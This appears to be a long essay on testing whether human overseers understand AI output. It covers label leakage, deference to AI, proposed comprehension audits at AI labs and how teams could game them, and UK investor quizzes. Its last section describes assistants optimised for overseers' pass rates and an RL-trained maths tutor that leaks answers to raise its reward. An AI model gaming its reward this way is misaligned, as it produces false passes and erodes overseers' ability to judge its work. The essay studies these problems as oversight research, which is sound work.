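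Poché and colleagues attribute this to what the examinees already knew about the task. Presumably the same texts misled both the examinees and the classifier. A surgeon's biography that mentions only a medical degree could be mistaken for a physician's, and the researchers had deliberately chosen groups of occupations that the classifier tended to confuse, such as dentists, physicians and surgeons. This way of scoring well would be dangerous in a human overseer, because if the same biographies misled her and the AI, she would predict its mistakes accurately and then approve them, thinking they were right.

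Adding explanations changed little. The researchers tried lists of concepts that the classifier associated with each label, scores for how much each word had influenced a label, and reasons written in ordinary language. Three of the four examinee models did slightly better with explanations, while the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse. Even the content of an explanation could make no difference. For "dentist", one method listed sensible words, including "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed only words that counted against the label, such as "Professor" and "Faculty". The examinees averaged 71.2% on that group of occupations with either method.

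The explanations may have contained little that the examinees didn't already know, or the examinees may have neglected them because working out the true label was easier. Poché and colleagues favour the second account but say that their results don't prove it. One finding that supports it is that explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where an examinee can't rely as much on solving the task. Telling the examinees to reproduce the classifier's answer even when they disagreed with it did not help and generally lowered their scores.

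The models tested were fairly small and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so these results can't show how often people take the same shortcut. People can take it, though, as the engineer does when she predicts what any sensible billing function would return.

### Explanations that give the answer away

Sometimes the examinee sees an explanation of the answer she has to predict. If the AI explains its label for a biography with the words "she has worked as a surgeon for 20 years", anyone can tell that the label is "surgeon" without reading the biography or knowing how the system treats harder cases. This is label leakage, in which an explanation reveals the answer without conveying the reasons for it.

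Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed an early correction. They had a language model predict each of an AI's answers three times, from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the model could predict the answer from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then worked out the average gain separately for items with leaking and non-leaking explanations, and gave the two averages equal weight:

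*adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)*

On a single item, an explanation's gain is 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. One item asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with "exhaustion" among the options. The explanation leaks the answer by stating that such runners are likely to be exhausted, and its gain is 1 because the examinee had predicted wrongly without it. Another item asks when people buy more products, and the answer to predict is "economic boom". The explanation, written by a person, consists of one of the wrong options. It does not leak the answer, and its gain is −1 because the examinee predicted correctly without it and wrongly with it.

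With invented figures for 100 items, the calculation looks like this:

| Items | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 48 (60%) | 76 (95%) | +35 points |
| 20 not leaking | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) | −5 points |
| All 100 | 60 (60%) | 87 (87%) | +27 points |

The examinee did 35 points better with explanations that gave the answer away and 5 points worse with those that didn't, so the adjusted score is the average, 15 points. The unadjusted gain was 27 points, but the explanations looked helpful only because most of them gave the answer away.

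The correction reduces the reward for leakage but does not remove it. An AI system could explain 90 of its 100 answers by repeating the answer and leave the other ten explanations blank. If the examinee is right 60% of the time without explanations, the gain is 40 points on the leaking items and zero on the rest. The adjusted score is the average of these two gains, 20 points, which is higher than the explanations in the table scored.

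The equal weighting also makes the score depend too heavily on a few items when nearly every explanation leaks. The researchers estimated that human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in a collection of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time in one based on the SNLI sentence pairs. At 97%, only 30 items in every 1,000 don't leak, and those 30 count for half the score.

Hase and colleagues do not think that leakage makes an explanation bad. A good reason usually reveals the conclusion it supports, and nobody could properly explain what is wrong with the billing function without showing that it is unsafe to release. But an examiner testing an overseer's understanding can let her study explanations of other cases beforehand and withhold the explanation of the case she has to predict.

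Poché and colleagues found that answers could still leak in a version of their test that replaced the label names with codes such as "Class_0" so that examinees could not simply solve the task themselves. They added a deliberately empty explanation that only named the class behind each code, for example by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". It scored higher than every other concept-based explanation they tested. An examinee that knows "Class_0" means surgeon can work out who is a surgeon without learning how the classifier tells surgeons from physicians. Deleting the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because an examinee that reads "teeth" can guess which code stands for dentists.

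They recommend including an empty explanation like this one as a leakage baseline whenever a test hides the labels. If a real explanation scores no higher than the baseline, its score is no evidence that it conveys anything beyond the name of the class. However, the baseline does not measure how much of a particular explanation's score comes from leakage. An informative explanation could also score below the baseline just because it reveals the label less directly.

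An examiner could use the same check with human overseers, by giving one group the AI's full explanations of some practice cases and another group only its answers. If both groups then predict new answers equally well, the test has detected no benefit from the explanations. This check matters most when developers train an assistant to raise the overseer's score, because the assistant can easily do that by giving the answer away. But the check needs enough people for two groups, and a team of five reviewers is too small.

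### Agreeing with the AI

Most of the relevant experiments on people use a related test, in which the overseer sees the AI's answer and decides whether it is right. The easy way to score well is to always agree with the AI. If it is right 90% of the time, the overseer will be too. In a prediction test with the same AI, someone who knows all the true answers also scores 90% by predicting that the AI will give them. Both scores equal the AI's accuracy, and neither person has to think about where the AI goes wrong.

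An overseer can score higher than the AI by answering the questions she knows and deferring to it on the rest. Suppose she knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the AI is right 75% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. She gets all of the 30% right and three-quarters of the other 70%, for a total of 82.5%, without evaluating any arguments. If the AI's accuracy rises to 98%, her advantage shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 0.6.

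Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say in *Confirmation Bias* that this strategy probably contributed to a well-known positive result. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone, and suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. A reanalysis of that study, described in an earlier version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that on factual questions people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. A replication showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that people did best when they relied on their own knowledge or accepted the model's first reply. But people may also have talked longer about the questions they found hardest, and the strategy does not account for their success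 on a separate reading task.

The researchers then tested people on subjects they knew little about. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could discuss each question with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its original answers.

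The participants did catch some of the model's mistakes, although that comparison makes them look worse than useless as overseers. The model's original answer was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and participants got 72 of those right (38%). The overall score implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. The table shows what these rates would produce if half of the model's answers had been wrong.

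| | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Score if the AI is right 75% of the time | Score if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 82% | 38% | 71% | 60% |
| Someone who always agrees | 100% | 0% | 75% | 50% |

On the original mix of questions, a person who never catches a mistake would rank above people who caught more than a third of them. That person would rank below them if the test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

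The 38% somewhat overstates how well participants checked the AI. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation, so a participant could get it right by deferring to the model. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or both. These 40 cases are the experiment's best evidence that people were checking the AI, although the researchers warn that the same methods may not work on a model that contradicts itself less.

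Half of the participants had also read arguments for both options before the conversation. They were not significantly more accurate overall than the other half (73% compared with 69%), but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. An examiner who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed this.

### Research that made people more confident in wrong answers

Participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on a question and could not look anything up. For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

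After their research, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value, but it still made them trust the AI more on the questions where oversight mattered. This happened even in a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

The researchers see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. For example, if an answer rests on five claims and only the last is false, someone who checks the first four will find them all true.

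Half of the participants also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. The list did not help overall, as participants averaged 73% with it and 74% without it. Both scores were close to what they would have got by always agreeing with GPT-4. A better list might have worked, since experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to steer a non-expert in a useful direction.

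Ten other people answered the same questions with online research but no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Still, we would expect this pattern if seeing the AI's answers moves everyone's score towards the AI's accuracy, raising the scores of weak participants and lowering those of strong ones.

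Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods of oversight, and that their results provide little evidence about whether more elaborate ones can succeed. The models they used were also much weaker than current ones. But like these participants, overseers in practice usually know the AI's verdict before they start checking it.

### Physicians and a failing AI

One possible remedy is to have overseers make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this on 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but had edited its recommendations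 so that they got steadily worse. They were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first classified the recording themselves and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The second group's unaided classifications did not get significantly worse, so the recordings had not simply become harder. From the second block on, participants did worse with the AI than the second group did without it.

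An overseer who always agreed with the AI would have scored 90% in the first block, more than the participants did, but only 50% over all 40 recordings, because the AI was right on 20 of them. A hospital that tested its physicians only while the system was working well would therefore give the highest marks to those who always agreed with it, and they would be the least able to cope when it failed.

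In the last block the AI was always wrong, so participants could be right only by disagreeing with it. They did so 58% of the time. Yet only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Many participants must have repeatedly rejected the system's recommendations without concluding that it had failed. A score based on individual decisions would not reveal this, although an overseer who understood what was happening would have stopped using the system.

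Participants did not benefit from making their own classification before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the last block, those who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The first group's confidence in their own judgment dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did, although their judgment was no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

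The trial exaggerates some features of a real malfunction, since few systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. Participants also had no patient to examine. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so it is unclear how much the mismatch contributed to the results there.

Other research is more favourable to judging first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong when physicians saw a language model's explanation first. In the heart-sound trial, the AI gave only a one-word recommendation, which may be easier to set aside than a fluent argument. An examiner who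 asks for the overseer's own judgment first gets a record of what she thought before the AI could influence her, though she may still abandon a correct judgment afterwards.

Better information about the AI may do more to reduce deference. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve people's decisions, but showing how it had done on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Participants did not report understanding the system any better. Self-reports are weak evidence, but the result is plausible because someone can learn that an AI often fails on a certain type of case without knowing why. That knowledge is useful at work, but in a comprehension test it would let an overseer score well by choosing when to defer, without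 understanding the AI's verdict.

### Testing overseers on the AI's mistakes

Solving the task and deferring both work because a good AI is usually right. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend including more of its mistakes in the test than would occur naturally. With two possible answers, an even mix of correct and incorrect AI answers is the safest. If the AI were wrong in 90% of the test cases, an overseer who noticed this could always disagree and score 90%.

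To oversample mistakes, the examiner first has to find them. If an AI is right 99% of the time, someone has to check about 5,000 answers to collect 50 mistakes. The collection also leaves out any mistakes the checkers missed, as did the collection of natural bugs in OpenAI's study.

An overseer who knows that half of the answers in a balanced test are wrong will be more suspicious than she is at work, where perhaps one in 100 is wrong. Like airport screeners, she may miss a larger share of what she is looking for when it is rare. The balanced score can distinguish her from someone who always agrees, but it can't predict how many mistakes she will catch at work. An examiner could keep the natural mix and report the results for right and wrong answers separately, but with one mistake per 100 answers, testing her on 20 mistakes would take 2,000 answers.

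Oversampling also doesn't deal with an overseer who makes the same mistakes as the AI. On some datasets, even examinees that had never seen the classifier at work matched at least 40% of its errors. To catch this, an examiner could ask the overseer both what the AI will answer and whether that answer will be right. In the case of the surgeon whose biography the AI labels "physician", an overseer who solves the task correctly will predict "surgeon", and one who falls for the same misleading details will predict "physician" but call it correct. To get both parts right, she has to say that the AI will answer "physician" and that this answer will be wrong. The test should still include cases that the AI gets right, or she could do well by assuming that it always falls for the obvious reading.

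## Coaching and cramming for an oral audit

An oral examiner can follow up on a suspicious answer, which a written test doesn't allow. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes oral examinations for staff at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime that stops work at such a company when the people responsible can't show that they understand it.

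### What the auditors examine

The auditors choose a contribution, which is a piece of research or engineering with its own purpose, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. It can contain hundreds of code changes. The people who directed the work and accepted the results have to answer for all of it, however much of it AI agents did. They attend a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, like a thesis defence. They can divide the questions among themselves, because the audit requires only that at least one of them can answer on each important point.

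How deep the answers must go depends on the subject.

| Tier | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team worked and why | Thorough knowledge |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and signs of proper care |
| Limited | The inside of the AI model, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole knows |

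The bottom tier exists because every team would fail without it, since nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does.

A team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. It passes conditionally if its gaps are in less critical parts or opened when somebody left, and it must close them by a deadline. It fails if it has even one critical gap or shows a pattern of weak answers about a central part of the work. The company must then pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal ones, until the team has learned what it was missing and the auditors have confirmed this. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything and the company must withdraw releases it has already made. A team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal.

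A team does not fail the audit for bad judgment alone. In one of the proposal's two invented cases, an engineer reran a benchmark after an odd result and reported only the second run. She can list the possible causes and says which one she would check first, but admits that she can't justify discarding the first run. Her team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because she knows what she did and what she left unresolved.

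By December 2026, nobody had reported trying the audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. The auditors would need to work inside the company for months. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Apollo Research reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that it has taken steps towards such a role. But neither company's promise covers testing what its staff understand.

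### Defences against coaching

Auditors guard against cramming by giving the team short notice. They first study the code, the results and the records of decisions without telling the team. They then announce the audit and hold the meeting too soon for the team to fill large gaps in its understanding. If the team stalls past the deadline, its releases go on hold until the meeting takes place.

Teams have a strong incentive to put off studying until the auditors announce which contributions they have chosen. If a company produces 500 contributions in a quarter and a team needs four hours to study each one properly, studying them all takes 2,000 hours. Studying only the 17 that the auditors choose takes 68. Bodkin and colleagues do not say how many days' notice a team should get, but even one day leaves time for four hours' study with a coding agent to explain the code. The team's researchers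 also know their field, like the PhD student in the greCAPTCHA trial who scored almost as well on a stranger's paper after only five minutes with it as on their own paper.

The company also proposes who attends, so it could send its best talker. To prevent this, the auditors compare the proposed list with the record of who did the work. They can summon other people and disregard anyone who had no part in the work.

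Keeping the agenda secret makes it harder to rehearse answers, but not impossible, because the proposal lists the kinds of question to expect, such as what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and how it changed. A coding agent could turn that list into 50 likely questions with model answers. The agenda also becomes easier to guess if the same auditors ask several teams similar questions and the teams talk to each other. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to rotate, which would help.

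Auditors use follow-up questions to catch memorised explanations. The other invented case concerns a program that trains many variants of a model, gives each a combined score for accuracy, reliability and safety, and passes the highest-scoring one to other teams. The team's leader describes all this correctly and gives a good reason for using a single score. An auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the leader answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in any missing measurement with the median of the completed runs. A run that crashed before its safety check would therefore get a middling safety score and could outrank runs that completed the check. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

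The question about unfinished runs works like the one about the drug trial's dropouts, because an explanation that is right for the normal case gives the wrong answer for the altered one. Bodkin and colleagues had an AI model draft the case and then edited it, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works. The result also depends heavily on the auditor, since the team might well have passed if he had accepted the leader's answer and moved on.

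To stop people from borrowing answers, the proposal bans AI-generated ones. Contributors may use an AI assistant to find and display their work but not to analyse it. This distinction will be hard to enforce, because an assistant that responds to "show me where we exclude unfinished runs" by opening the right page has already done part of the thinking. But the auditors can consider how much effort an answer required, so a team that has to look everything up will do badly.

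Some teams will have learned about their work only after approving it. Contributors must say when an answer rests on something they found out later, and the auditors look for evidence from the time of approval, such as design documents and records of decisions. Missing documents count against the team. But a coding agent can write excellent design documents that nobody reads. Transcripts of staff's exchanges with their agents would be better evidence, because they show whether anyone questioned the agent or changed its plans. Bodkin and colleagues propose using such transcripts to choose which teams to examine more closely, though they warn that healthy-looking indicators do not prove understanding. The team in the second case had passed all its automatic checks, and a colleague had reviewed every change.

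The last defence removes one motive for cheating. A failed audit must not lead to discipline or hurt anyone's performance review, so a contributor who says "I don't know" should have little to fear. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation, and they hope that audits will have a similar effect without individual punishment. But a failed audit can still hold up a release that the whole company is waiting for, and colleagues may want that release badly enough to coach the person who has to answer for it, even if her own job is safe.

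Auditors may also fail a team they suspect of cheating. This risks failing a team that understands the material, because a fluent answer sounds much the same whether it comes from rehearsal or long familiarity.

### Cramming that produces understanding

Suppose a team hears about its audit on Monday, studies hard, and really understands its contribution by Wednesday. If coaching means raising the score more than the understanding, their studying doesn't count as coaching, since both went up. The team can now recognise a flaw in the work and object to its release.

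Bodkin and colleagues still discount it, under the name "unrepresentative passing". They want to know whether the team understood the work when approving it, because approval without understanding is meaningless. Anything the team learned on Tuesday came too late to inform that decision, and by then a flaw may have entered a trained model, where it is hard to remove. The audited contribution is also a sample. In the example above, it stands for about 28 others that nobody examined and that the team's work on Tuesday did not cover.

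This is a good reason, but it applies to only one of the two things a company might want to learn from an audit. If the company is deciding whether to release this contribution, understanding gained just before the audit is as useful as understanding gained months earlier. The proposal itself accepts late learning, since a team that fails can get its release back by studying what it didn't know and showing that it now knows it. Cramming is a problem when the company uses the result to judge how well its staff understand everything else. Auditors could report the two separately, with one grade for what the team understands now and another for what it understood at approval.

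A later test would show whether crammed knowledge lasts. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* suggests a delayed change request, in which programmers modify their AI-assisted work some time after their exchange with the AI. People also forget things they once understood, so the auditors would have to compare the crammers with teams that had known their work from the start.

If the prospect of an audit leads people to study their work before approving it, the audits are working. Whether it does depends partly on how likely an audit is. If auditors randomly pick 17 of a quarter's 500 contributions, a team responsible for ten of the 500 has about a 29% chance of facing at least one audit.

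### How many audits it takes

Bodkin and colleagues want the audits to reveal a general loss of understanding, so they calculate how many it takes to find at least one failure. If a share *p* of contributions would fail, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, then

*chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

When a quarter of contributions fail, each audit has a 75% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 17 audits all find nothing is 0.75¹⁷, or 0.8%, so there is a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, which is enough to prompt closer scrutiny.

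This assumes that every team that should fail does fail. If a share *g* of those teams pass through coaching or cramming, the auditors see a failure rate of *p*(1 − *g*). The table starts from a true rate of 25%.

| Failing teams that slip through | Failure rate the auditors see | Chance that 17 audits find a failure | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 99% | 17 |
| 60% | 10% | 83% | 44 |
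| 80% | 5% | 58% | 90 |

An 83% chance is fairly good, so the audits could reveal a problem even if most of the unprepared teams passed. They would be much worse at showing that teams are prepared. If 17 audits find no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate auditors would observe is below about 16%. But if 60% of the teams that should fail pass instead, an observed rate of 16% corresponds to a true rate of 40%.

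The table also assumes that each team games the audit independently. Suppose instead that one coaching guide circulates through the whole company, with a 60% chance of working for every team and a 40% chance of working for none. Audits still miss 60% of failing teams on average, but now 17 audits find a failure only about 40% of the time, and more audits can't raise that above 40%. A leak of the auditors' usual questions could therefore do more harm than many teams cramming separately.

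The 60% figure is invented, and the proposed pilot would not supply a real one. A failure during the pilot would not restrict development, so teams would have less reason to cheat than under the full scheme. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that if the pilot revealed few gaps, the result could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audit failed to detect that they didn't.

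### Quizzes for British investors

Financial firms in the United Kingdom have used comprehension tests for years. Those that promote crowdfunded shares, loans between individuals or cryptoassets to the public generally have to check that a customer understands the risks before they process her order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates them, calls this an appropriateness assessment, and it is often an online quiz. The topics suggested for cryptoassets in *COBS 10 Appropriateness*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, include the risks of losing all the money, being unable to sell, and losing the assets in a cyberattack. The firm writes and marks the quiz, and it gets the customer's business if she passes.

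The FCA's January 2022 consultation paper, *Strengthening our financial promotion rules for high risk investments, including cryptoassets*, reported that 41% of the crowdfunding and lending platforms that answered the regulator's questions had no limit on how often or how quickly customers could retake the quiz. Only 2% changed the questions for the next attempt. Many told customers exactly which answers had counted against them. Some printed hints above the questions or warned customers that they were about to give a wrong answer. On message boards, customers discussed taking the quiz more than 20 times until they passed.

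Those practices made the quiz easy to beat. Suppose a customer must answer ten questions correctly, each with three options. If the firm tells her after each attempt which answers were wrong, she can try a different option for those and will pass by the third attempt, even if she knows nothing. With yes-or-no questions, she will pass by the second. If the firm tells her only that she failed, she faces 59,049 possible combinations of answers to the three-option quiz.

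The regulator then introduced rules that deal with these tactics in turn, which are now in the FCA's *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments*. The last two entries in the table are guidance and the rest are binding.

| Earlier practice | Current position |
|---|---|
| Hints and warnings during the quiz | No help or feedback that might affect the answers |
| Telling customers which answers were wrong | Firms may name only the broad topics |
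| Same questions on a retake | Different questions each time |
| Immediate retakes without limit | A wait of at least 24 hours after the second failure and every later one |
| Yes-or-no questions | At least three plausible answers in multiple-choice questions |
| Urging customers to try again | Firms may mention a retake but should not encourage it |

The consultation had proposed a 24-hour wait after the first failure too, but the final rules allow one immediate retake. The cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com tells customers about this retake on its help page *UK Onboarding Quizzes (Appropriateness Assessment + Client Categorisation)*.

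Under these rules, customers can still improve their odds of passing by retaking the test. A customer with an 80% chance of getting any given question right will get all ten right on about 11% of attempts. Over 20 attempts with new questions each time, she has a 90% chance of passing at least once, even if she learns nothing between attempts. The waiting periods only spread those attempts over at least 18 days. Some firms have gone further than the rules require and permanently exclude customers after a certain number of failures.

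### When the examiner profits from a pass

The stronger rules took effect in February 2023. That year, the regulator, the FCA, examined 13 firms. Its *Financial Promotions for high-risk investments* (2023) reported that parts of some quizzes seemed "designed to ensure consumers pass". In one quiz, the options followed a pattern such as true, true, false, and the odd one out was always correct. In another, the right answer was always much longer than the wrong ones. Some firms reused their questions with the answers in a different order.

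The FCA's review the following year, *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024), found similar problems at cryptoasset firms. In one quiz, "all of the above" was the right answer whenever it was offered. Some firms asked customers to rate their own knowledge and gave them points for rating it highly. Most firms set a pass mark that allowed some wrong answers, and the regulator warned that a customer could pass such a quiz while misunderstanding a key risk.

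The regulator assessed the quizzes rather than the customers, so its reviews don't show how many people passed without understanding. A bad quiz also doesn't prove that the firm wanted its customers to pass, since careless question writers leave the same clues. But a firm that loses a sale whenever a customer fails has little reason to look for those clues.

Firms followed the rules better where compliance was easy to check. All 13 firms in the first review made customers wait at least 24 hours after two failures in a row, and most had enough questions to avoid repeats. But several interpreted the waiting rule leniently, imposing a wait after every second failure instead of after every failure from the second on. That cuts the minimum time for 20 attempts from 18 days to nine. The worst lapses were in how firms wrote the questions, where the rules leave more to the examiner's judgment.

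The same is likely to happen with audits of AI researchers. A review board can easily check how much notice a team received and who attended, but it will have more difficulty checking whether the auditor pressed hard enough. The regulator could spot the long answers by reading the quizzes, but a record of a lenient audit won't show the questions the auditor should have asked. The proposed pilot would require two auditors to agree on at least 90% of their ratings, but two equally lenient auditors would easily meet that target.

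An employer that quizzes its own overseers is in the same position as the investment firm, because every failure delays its product. This is partly why Bodkin and colleagues prefer outside auditors. But outside auditors may depend on the company for income or continued access, and there are only a few such companies to work for. They might also avoid awkward audits, since the proposal lets them drop any contribution outside the random sample after studying the documents. The strongest safeguard that Bodkin and colleagues suggest is a legal requirement for audits in which the company can't choose its auditor.

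Whoever supervises the auditors could also test them. The supervisor would give engineers from another team two days and a coding agent to study a contribution they had no part in, then send them to an audit as if the work were theirs. The supervisor would have to alter the auditors' records so that they didn't recognize the engineers as outsiders. The share of these engineers who passed would be a rough estimate of how often unprepared teams pass. Investment quizzes would be easier to test this way, by giving them to people who know nothing about cryptoassets.

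## Assistants rewarded when the person they help passes

An AI assistant can also do the coaching. Suppose the company that makes the engineer's coding agent records how often users pass the quiz on the changes they approve, and keeps adjusting the agent to raise that rate. The agent might learn to explain its code better, but it might also learn to include likely quiz answers in its report, which would raise the pass rate through false passes. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting false passes, because the pass rate doesn't distinguish them from real ones.

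### Two ways to raise a pass rate

In the earlier example of 100 overseers, the share who understood (*u*) was 60%, their pass rate (*s*) was 90% and everyone else's (*f*) was 30%. The overall pass rate, *us* + (1 − *u*)*f*, was 66%. Teaching one more overseer in 100 to understand raises the pass rate by *s* − *f*, or 0.6 points. Raising *f* by one point adds 1 − *u*, or 0.4 points. Teaching therefore adds more at first, but this can change as *f* rises. Once *f* is 80%, one more overseer who understands adds only 0.1 points, because she would probably have passed anyway. Once 93% of overseers understand, another point of *f* adds only 0.07 points. Progress on either route makes the other less rewarding, so an assistant that starts on one will tend to stay on it.

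Giving hints about the quiz is also faster than teaching. An assistant might need half an hour to teach an engineer to work out a refund by herself, but only one sentence to tell her that the quiz often covers cancelled charges.

An assistant can come to raise overseers' pass rates in three ways. Its developer can reward it for passes through reinforcement learning, which makes the responses that led to passes more likely. An organisation can try several assistants and keep the one whose users pass most often. Or the assistant can aim for a pass deliberately, even if it has never been rewarded for one, because it knows about the test and the overseer has asked for help with it.

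Selection favours whichever effect varies more between assistants. Suppose that assistants typically differ by 3 points in how many overseers they bring to understanding, and by 10 points in how far they raise *f*. At the starting values above, these differences change the pass rate by 1.8 and 4 points. If the two effects are independent and roughly normally distributed, the winner's lead splits between them on average in proportion to the squares of those changes, 3.2 to 16, so about five-sixths of it comes from false passes. If assistants differed more in how well they teach, most of the lead would come from understanding.

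### A tutor trained on its student's score

The closest experiment so far comes from education. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained an AI mathematics tutor at ETH Zurich by rewarding it when its student could solve the problem after their conversation. The tutor was a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the student was another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers chose problems that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own, using 10,000 for training and 500 for testing.

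In each dialogue of up to 16 turns, either the student opened with an attempt or the tutor opened by asking for one. The student then tried the same problem several times with the whole dialogue still in front of it. An AI judge also checked the dialogue, twice for whether the tutor had given away the answer and twice for whether it had helped in the way a teacher should. The reward was

*r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ*

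where *r_sol* is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, and *r_ped* is 1 if the dialogue passed every check and 0 if it failed any. The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much a failed check costs.

Suppose a student gets the answer right 95% of the time after the tutor has stated it, and 65% of the time after good guidance. With λ at 0, stating the answer earns 0.95 and guidance earns 0.65. With λ at 0.5, stating the answer earns 0.45. Stating the answer earns more than guidance whenever λ is below 0.3. The tutor held eight dialogues on each problem, and training made it more likely to repeat what it had done in those that scored above the group's average.

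The table shows how much more often the student solved the test problems after the dialogue than before, and how often the tutor leaked the solution. A judge from a different model family measured the leaks, so that the tutor could not score well just by satisfying the judge used in its training.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
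| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Training on the score alone roughly tripled both the gain and the leaks. Tutors with a low penalty gave answers away even when instructed not to, sometimes by asking a question such as "2+3=?" that was the only step left for the student. But with a penalty of 0.5, the tutor kept 85% of the unpenalised gain and leaked less often than before training, so most of the improvement did not depend on leaks that the judge could recognise. The figures don't fall steadily as the penalty λ rises, so some of the difference between neighbouring settings is probably noise.

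A school that chose a tutor by the student's score on the same test would take DeepSeek V3 and reject both versions of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. Among the models that the researchers had not trained, DeepSeek V3 produced the largest gain, 39.3 points, but leaked the solution in 46.6% of dialogues. The two versions of LearnLM produced the smallest gains in the whole comparison, 1.5 and 4.3 points, but they leaked least and got the highest marks for teaching from a separate scoring model. Rejecting them might not be entirely a mistake, since Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that the newer LearnLM withholds too much from students who need direct help.

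The only student was simulated by a model that did not change between dialogues, so it could not learn in the ordinary sense. Its score measured what it could do while the tutor's words were still in view. This makes the experiment weak evidence about education, but the student's situation is fairly close to that of an engineer who answers her quiz with the agent's report open.

### Led to the answer by hints

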